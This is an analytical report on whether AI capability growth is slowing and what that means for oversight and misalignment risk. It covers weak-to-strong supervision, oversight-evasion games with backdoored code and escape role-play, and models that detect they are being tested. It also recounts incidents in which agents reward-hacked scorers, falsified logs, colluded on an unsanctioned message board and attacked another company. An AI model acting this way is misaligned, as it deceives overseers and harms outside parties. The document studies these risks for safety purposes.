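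### A steep rise without a break

Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, gives three reasons why risk rises with capability in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*. First, more capable systems will probably do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read, and more of their training will consist of long tasks done alone. Both make them more likely to deceive their developers without anyone noticing. Second, people will use them more, give them more access and check them less. Third, if they turn against their developers, they are more likely to succeed at sabotage, escaping control or taking power.

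Redwood Research offers one author's rough guesses, not based on data, about the risk if a developer makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. AI systems that speed up AI research threefold would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for systems barely able to do the research without people.

The guesses put the risk 20 times higher at a tenfold speed-up than at a threefold one. If the risk is the chance of misalignment multiplied by the opportunities to do harm and the chance of success, a rise of about 2.7 times in each would be enough to produce that increase. The total risk could therefore seem to cross a threshold even if none of the three changed abruptly.

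Redwood Research also predicts that serious misalignment will become plausible well before the overall risk becomes large, though it is less sure of this if models keep reasoning in readable text. If capability levelled off between those two points, developers would have systems they couldn't trust but which probably couldn't do much damage. Even a model that had stopped improving would become more dangerous if developers gave it more access and checked it less.

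### When skill carries over and good behaviour doesn't

Soares expects a sharper break, which he calls a "sharp left turn", and for a different reason. He argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. When a system begins to do well far outside its training, its skills will carry over to the new situations but its good behaviour won't. Training on almost any task teaches a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons are useful whatever its goal. Nothing comparable moves its goal towards what people want. A developer may have trained the system to accept being switched off, but once it can plan in unfamiliar domains, accepting this conflicts with nearly any goal it might have, and Soares expects it to stop doing so.

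Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants by giving them appetites such as hunger. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they kept the appetites but started using contraception. But this is a single case, and natural selection has no foresight. Developers can anticipate the problem, and Soares grants that this gives them a better chance. Others reply that humans became more capable than other animals through culture, so human evolution may not show that a new mind can suddenly far surpass the rest of the world.

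*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* accepts that capabilities generalise further than alignment does, but denies that this makes alignment extremely hard. On this view, the difficulty depends on whether developers can build a system that wants to stay aligned before its abilities take off. If they can, it makes no difference how far those abilities then advance. A commenter on the post adds that a capable agent has a reason to protect its existing goals, so if those goals are close enough to what people want, it will look for its own weaknesses and avoid situations that might expose them. The same tendency would make a bad goal harder to correct, so the outcome depends on how close the goals must be to what people want, which nobody has measured.

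Gradualists expect each generation of systems to differ only modestly from the last. If so, developers can see which methods have stopped working and fix them, and they can use systems they trust to help align slightly more capable ones.

Soares admits that his view is hard to test in advance. He expects models to keep improving on measures of good behaviour until the break comes, so high scores don't count against his view. He considers a language model's skill at answering moral questions little evidence either way. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems pass some impressive level of ability without a break might also change it.

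The gradualist prediction is easier to refute. If developers train successive generations with the same method, the failure rate should rise gradually, even on tasks that only the newest generation can do. Suppose a coding agent trained never to edit tests edits them anyway in 1% of small repairs. A gradualist might expect that rate to reach 2% or 3% when the agent's successor starts writing whole programs. Soares would expect the successor to write the programs well and largely ignore the rule.

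The evidence so far is indirect. After o3 and o4-mini were trained on a written policy against covert actions, they also took fewer covert actions in unfamiliar tests. This supports the view that the problem changes gradually, although the models' awareness of being tested explains some of the improvement. Pan and colleagues' experiments with simulated agents support the view that it changes suddenly, since the true reward sometimes fell abruptly at a certain network size. But those agents had no prior understanding of what people wanted.

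### Can a weaker model train a stronger one?

The gradualist plan depends on each new system being only a little more capable than its overseer. But even then, the overseer needs a way to pass on more than it can judge for itself.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

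share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest supervisor, the strongest student typically recovered about 25%. Rewarding the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even where these disagreed with the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Larger students were also less likely to copy their supervisors' mistakes, although they had more capacity to do so.

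The results were much worse on the task closest to specifying a goal, which was predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This share changed little as the gap widened, so the shortfall grew. With 10% recovery, a student whose ceiling is 10 points above its supervisor ends up 9 points below that ceiling, and one whose ceiling is 30 points above ends up 27 points below. When the gap was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as training continued, because they had begun to fit the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this reading with a theoretical analysis in which the main limits are the supervisor's quality and training the student too hard on the supervisor's labels.

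On chess puzzles, student models recovered little of their full ability when trained on labels from a much weaker supervisor. They did considerably better when Burns and colleagues passed the labels through two models of intermediate size. The same procedure gave small gains on the language tasks and none on predicting human preferences.

These experiments are old, and they leave out part of the problem. The strong models had been trained on a great deal of human-level work, so the labels could elicit knowledge the models already had. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues also point out that future models will probably have learned human errors very well and may imitate them more easily than a small model's errors. The experiments measured whether the strong models gave correct answers, but none involved a model that had a reason to hide a correct answer it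 could have given.

### When the stronger model tries to get away with something

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave the stronger model such a reason. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to stop it. Each model got separate ratings as evader and overseer on the Elo scale from chess. If the evader's rating in a game exceeds the overseer's by *d* points, then

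chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>).

A side has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. The researchers compared these ratings with general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

| Game | What the evader does | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
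|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues an assigned side to a judge | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious function in a program | Evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The success rates are extrapolated from fitted lines and assume the best number of intermediate overseers. The figure for debate looks good only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The wargame is a role-play in which a third model decides what happens, so its 9.4% is weak evidence about stopping a real escape. In the code game, more capable evaders won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable evaders.

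Engels and colleagues also analysed what happens when people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, trust that one if oversight succeeds, and repeat. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies their formula to a game that gives the overseer a 600-point advantage when both sides have equal general ability, and to a game that favours neither. It assumes that the target system is 1,000 points above the first overseer and that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings in the game.

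| Number of steps | Success if the game favours the overseer | Success if it favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.004% |

Small steps work well when the task favours the overseer, but they are useless or harmful when it doesn't. Even in the best result, oversight fails more than a third of the time. Engels and colleagues compare this with the US standard for aircraft, which is fewer than one fatality in 100,000 hours. They model the steps as independent, so they would underestimate the failure rate if a flaw that one overseer missed made the next overseer less reliable.

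### What levelling off would do to the gap

If the gap between overseers and AI matters more than the AI's absolute level of capability, a plateau in AI capability could help by giving overseers time to catch up. In a game that favours neither side, cutting a 400-point gap to 200 raises the chance of successful oversight from 9% to 24%, and closing the gap raises it to 50%. Raising it further requires a task that favours the overseer. For a coding agent, this might mean smaller changes, clearer specifications and programs that are easier to check.

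But a plateau would also limit any AI system that helps with oversight. Overseers would have to improve in other ways, such as by studying the same model for years, building better tools for examining it and learning from its past failures. This seems feasible if AI levels off slightly above human ability, but much less feasible if it levels off far above it. A slowdown would offer some of the same benefit, since overseers would have more time for each gain in capability.

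Being able to oversee a system helps only if someone does it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap differently, as the amount of oversight that AI research needs minus the amount it gets, and observes that a company may skip checks it could make, because they take time or money. Automating the research could widen that gap by creating more work to check, or narrow it by supplying better monitoring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols for overseeing stronger models in production. A plateau would give companies time to adopt these protocols, but they might also feel less need to.

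### Models that notice the test

Once a model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere, so this threshold matters more than most for verification.

In a 2026 OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced this ability through a part of o3's training that rewarded capability and included no alignment tests. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It made no such remarks in capability tests. In both kinds of test, however, it reasoned more about how it might be scored or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming, and later training runs showed similar increases. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length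 of reasoning stayed about the same.

The model didn't generally behave better as it reasoned more about oversight. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same. In one, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the rate fluctuated with no significant net change. Later training made the evidence harder to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the final version of o3 did so 0.7% of the time, down from 95.2%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model became honest or just stopped writing down its thoughts about the scoring.

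It is less clear that this ability comes with scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability follows a power law in model size, so each doubling of size multiplies it by about the same factor. But according to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), that result typically relied on only one or two sizes per model family.

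*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covered more open models and found that size had a weak effect on how well they recognize tests. It measured the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. The best model scored 0.71, below the 0.82 people scored in earlier work. Models could therefore keep getting better at recognizing tests even if they stopped getting larger, as long as developers kept changing how they train them.

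Leading models have already caused practical difficulties, and one passed the threshold for an outside evaluator. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how the evaluator declined to give a verdict on the model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

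The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Many already had a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. They tried to hide the cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents were reward hacking to get a test score, yet this led to an attack on another company. It illustrates Bostrom's point that an agent with a narrow goal can have reason to acquire information and resources far beyond its task.

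The incident fits Redwood's account well, since the harm required agents with enough access to reach other systems and enough skill to exploit them. Its support for Soares is less clear. As he would predict, the agents' skill carried over to a new situation but their respect for limits didn't. But weaker models were already cheating on tests, so models had never reliably respected limits, and gradualists could have expected the same habit to do more damage in more capable models.

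Separating the agents was no longer enough to stop them from cooperating, which is a kind of threshold. Axios reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

Overseers could still work out afterwards what had happened. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents wrote out their reasoning in readable text. If later models do more of their reasoning internally, investigators will have much less evidence in a similar case.

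## Have gains in reasoning capability been levelling off?

A plateau would give overseers time to catch up, but there was little sign of one by the autumn of 2026. The two broadest measures of AI capability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), both kept rising for as long as they gave usable readings. But both mostly cover tasks that a computer can score. Evidence on other kinds of work is thinner, and the results are less impressive.

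### Measuring tasks in human hours

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR. METR pays people with relevant experience to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it estimates them. An AI agent then tries each task several times. For a task that takes people a time *t*, METR assumes that

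chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both values to the agent's results. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

METR's March 2026 analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is roughly 0.6. The curve predicts success on 93% of ten-minute tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is this shallow, small changes in success rate can move the horizon a lot. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60%, its horizon would double. METR's suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so about three more successes would raise the success rate on those tasks by ten percentage points.

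With this method, failing easy tasks can also lengthen a model's measured horizon. The failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean, as people often assume, that the agent can work alone for 12 hours, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so somebody who knew the code would need less time. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result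 instead of running an automatic check.

Other kinds of work can have very different horizons. In METR's January 2026 list of limitations, one of the paper's main authors reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

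In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured many models. The table gives the January figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 and later figures for the last two models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (updated version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
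| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12 hours. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, so the figure in the last row is a lower limit.

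How fast the horizon doubles depends on the starting date and the set of tasks. METR's January 2026 update gives these doubling times:

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks | Growth per year, enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns. The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, so growth sped up. But some of the difference between the results on the two sets of tasks comes from the change of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper although no model had changed.

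In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6's horizon falling from about 14.5 hours to 12. That change is small compared with the more than seven doublings since GPT-4.

The latest figures are also uncertain for other reasons. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone, which nobody could have trained on, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public ones. Most other reasonable analyses of the data also lower the 50% horizons of recent models, usually by less than the error bars. These problems make it hard to tell how capability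 changed over a few months. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error bars for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the two models came out 15 months apart and differ obviously in ability.

### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the ECI by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. For a related index of mathematical ability, Epoch explains the statistics. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is then

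1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>).

The ECI estimates all of these together, which puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. The 14-point rate is the slope of a line Epoch fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026. The table compares some of those models' scores with the line and adds GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

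| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

Astra's score is the most informative because Epoch had not used it to fit the trend line. The 90% prediction interval for a model released on Astra's release date was 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra scored near the middle. Epoch occasionally re-estimates the index, which shifts scores by around a point, so the match could be slightly worse than it looks. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was about 15 points a year.

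In the same data, a pause is easy to mistake for a plateau. The record rose by only 0.3 points between August and October 2025, then by nearly five over the next two months. Similarly, no model beat Fable 5 between June and September 2026, until Astra did.

A single score hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 170 on a version of the ECI for mathematics and 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. If he is right, a straight line on the ECI doesn't show that capability is rising steadily, and a bend in the line wouldn't show that it had slowed.

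The two measures imply fairly similar rates of progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the 50% horizon since 2023. So linear growth in ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

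### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had changed pace on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. Three were a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could bend once. The other five could only stay straight or steepen over time, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To avoid favouring a curve just because it fit past data, Epoch fitted each one to the data up to a given date and measured its errors on later models, mainly those from the next six months. It then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the test.

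On three of the four metrics, the single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The pair of lines predicted best across those three metrics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

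WeirdML V2 was the only exception, with a single straight line fitting its data best. Models get five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the rate of progress could have gone undetected.

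None of the eight curves can level off towards a ceiling, and only the pair of lines and the bending line could have shown a slowdown. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but it didn't compare continued growth with a plateau. Epoch also warns that the three accelerating metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

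Progress may have sped up again inside at least one company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks the company's use of AI in research caused most of the speed-up.

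Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. The public ECI data up to Astra fit a steady trend well enough, so the case for a second acceleration depends heavily on evidence that few people have seen.

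### A curve that levels off

Growth that will eventually stop can look exponential for a long time. For example, a time horizon that starts at about one hour and doubles every four months would at first look similar to one with the same early growth that follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve towards a ceiling of 64 hours.

| Month | Exponential (hours) | Logistic (hours) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
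| 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 12 | 8 | 7.1 | 11% |
| 16 | 16 | 12.8 | 20% |
| 20 | 32 | 21.3 | 33% |
| 24 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 32 | 256 | 51 | 80% |
| 40 | 1,024 | 60 | 94% |

The logistic curve reaches its inflection point, where it stops steepening, in month 24, at half its ceiling. Until then it is always at least half the exponential, and a factor of two is about the size of METR's usual error in either direction. It is also hard to tell from early data where the ceiling is. If the ceiling were 640 hours instead of 64, the reading in month 16 would be 15.6 hours rather than 12.8, a difference too small for any single measurement of this kind to detect. Measuring a series of models helps, but they are all tested on the same few long tasks. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data, since tiny changes in the early part lead to wildly different ceilings.

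Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one anyway, and argued that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth. They used METR's original results for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and the function

*h* = γ × σ(δ<sub>1</sub>*d* + δ<sub>2</sub>),

where *h* is the 50% horizon, *d* is the model's release date and σ is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. The best fit had its inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

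The function's ceiling is γ, and since σ equals one half at the inflection, γ is twice the fitted horizon on that date. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The fitted horizon at the inflection in early June must have been around 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

Models passed that level almost at once. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data, and METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes on the same original tasks, although the confidence interval included the 200-minute ceiling. Later figures come from METR's enlarged suite, which gave GPT-5 a 55% longer horizon than the original tasks did, so the ceiling should be raised to about 310 minutes for a fair comparison. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is more than twice that. Even its horizon on private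 tasks is well above the raised ceiling, and Mythos Preview's horizon is at least three times the ceiling.

Growth also didn't slow as a logistic curve requires. On such a curve, the percentage growth rate has halved by the inflection point and keeps falling. The time horizon doubled about every 149 days between GPT-4 and o3, and about every 115 days between o3 and Opus 4.6. With the lower, private-task figure for Opus 4.6, the second doubling time becomes roughly 160 days, which is only slightly slower than before.

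Part of the trouble was how Ge and colleagues scored the fit. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the early models hardly affected the result. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of three seconds, when METR had measured about five minutes, would be penalised as much as one that missed the newest model's 173 minutes by 3%. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to METR's curve. They also tested both curves on the data used to fit them, rather than on later models as Epoch did.

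Their second model has held up better, or at least nobody has refuted it. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

*h* = γ<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. The fit puts the inflection for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. When one technology levels off as another takes off, their product can keep growing almost exponentially, as long as new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues expected the combined curve and METR's exponential to stay close until about July 2026, but by then METR's tasks had become too easy to show which curve fit better. Astra's ECI score in September showed no bend, but that is only three months after the supposed inflection, and an inflection comes well before a plateau.

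Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The worked example above supports their point about fragility. The ceiling implied by their simpler curve was wrong, but a good exponential fit so far doesn't rule out a higher one.

### When a test stops measuring

Scores also flatten when a test runs out of hard questions. If a benchmark's questions are all equally difficult, Epoch's formula with *a* = 1 gives a score of 50% to a model whose ability matches that difficulty. The score rises to 88% when the model's ability increases by two units, to 98% after two more, and to 99.8% after another two. These equal improvements add 38 points, 10 points and less than 2, so progress appears to stop even though ability increases by the same amount each time.

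OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as 98%, which leaves later models almost no room to improve. METR's task suite has a milder version of this problem. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, the tasks that drove the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. No task in the enlarged suite takes more than 30 hours, so METR has few tasks that could show a stronger model's advantage.

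The software around a model, known as a harness, can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features from OpenAI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the standard harness lets the model keep notes of its choice, while the other also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Comparing models tested with different harnesses could therefore show a 37-point gain that came only from the harness, or hide a real gain of that size. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports a caution from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, that even a perfect score on closed puzzles wouldn't prove general intelligence.

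Reward hacking can make a measurement almost meaningless, as it did when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
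|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the usual rule puts Sol below Mythos and roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that progress had stalled.

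Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underrate an agent that might have solved the task properly if the exploit hadn't been there, while counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. METR calls none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, and Sol's ECI score of about 161 is consistent with that. As agents get better at exploiting a proxy objective, that proxy becomes a worse measure of their capability.

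### Reliability and real work

The most obvious evidence for slower progress is the gap between 50% and 80% horizons. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is only a tenth of its 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon matters more to someone who needs dependable work. The METR author who listed the measure's limits adds that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and that METR has far too few tasks to measure horizons at 99%.

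But GPT-4 already had this gap, with an 80% horizon of about a minute, far shorter than its 50% horizon, and both have grown enormously since. METR also reads both figures from the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements. Other reasonable curves give recent models longer 80% horizons, in some cases twice as long. Although the gap is good evidence that models are unreliable on tasks they can sometimes do, it only weakly suggests that improvement has slowed.

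Naam raises a more serious challenge, based on how AI performs inside the companies that build it. OpenAI published monthly success rates for its own research tasks, sorted by length, and Google released a similar chart for a single period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He first read OpenAI's figures for January to July 2026 as flat. With the fuller November data, he describes growth from June to October as far slower than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

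Part of the difference in level arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a capable newcomer. An expert might be up to ten times faster, by the estimate Naam cites, but that still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The rest is presumably because real work is vaguer and more entangled with other work than a benchmark task is. This is Naam's main point, and it is persuasive.

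Naam's claim about the rate is harder to assess because it covers less than a year, OpenAI changed its method between the two releases, and he adjusts the success rate for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they give a better model harder problems of the same nominal length, its measured success can stay flat while its ability rises. OpenAI's data can't separate these effects without a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts. But the data cover the work most relevant to claims about AI improving itself, and rapid gains on benchmarks have not produced equally rapid gains in that work.

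METR has itself begun to test less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents its new results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that some capabilities are still improving exponentially while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

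Up to the autumn of 2026, gains on problems with checkable answers had not levelled off, and they had come faster since late 2024 than before. Performance on work that needs judgement started lower, and nobody has tracked it for long enough to say whether progress has slowed or was always slow. This is awkward for goal specification, because models have improved quickly at satisfying tests but much less at writing good ones.

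## What could make gains level off, and at what level?

Several things could slow or stop the rise in AI capability. Extra training could bring smaller gains, companies could run short of data, chips, power or money, and current designs could have a built-in limit. Some tasks may also leave little room to outperform people. Most of the proposed limits imply a slowdown, and the few that imply a plateau apply to a particular model or kind of task.

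### Bigger models and the "wall" of 2024

Pretraining has diminishing returns. As developers use more computation, usually called compute, a model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a power law,

avoidable error ∝ *C*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *C* is the amount of compute and α is a small number. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then cuts the avoidable error by about 11%, and halving it takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much. OpenAI scaled up pretraining by about that factor between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A power law never goes flat, but the next halving would take another factor of a million.

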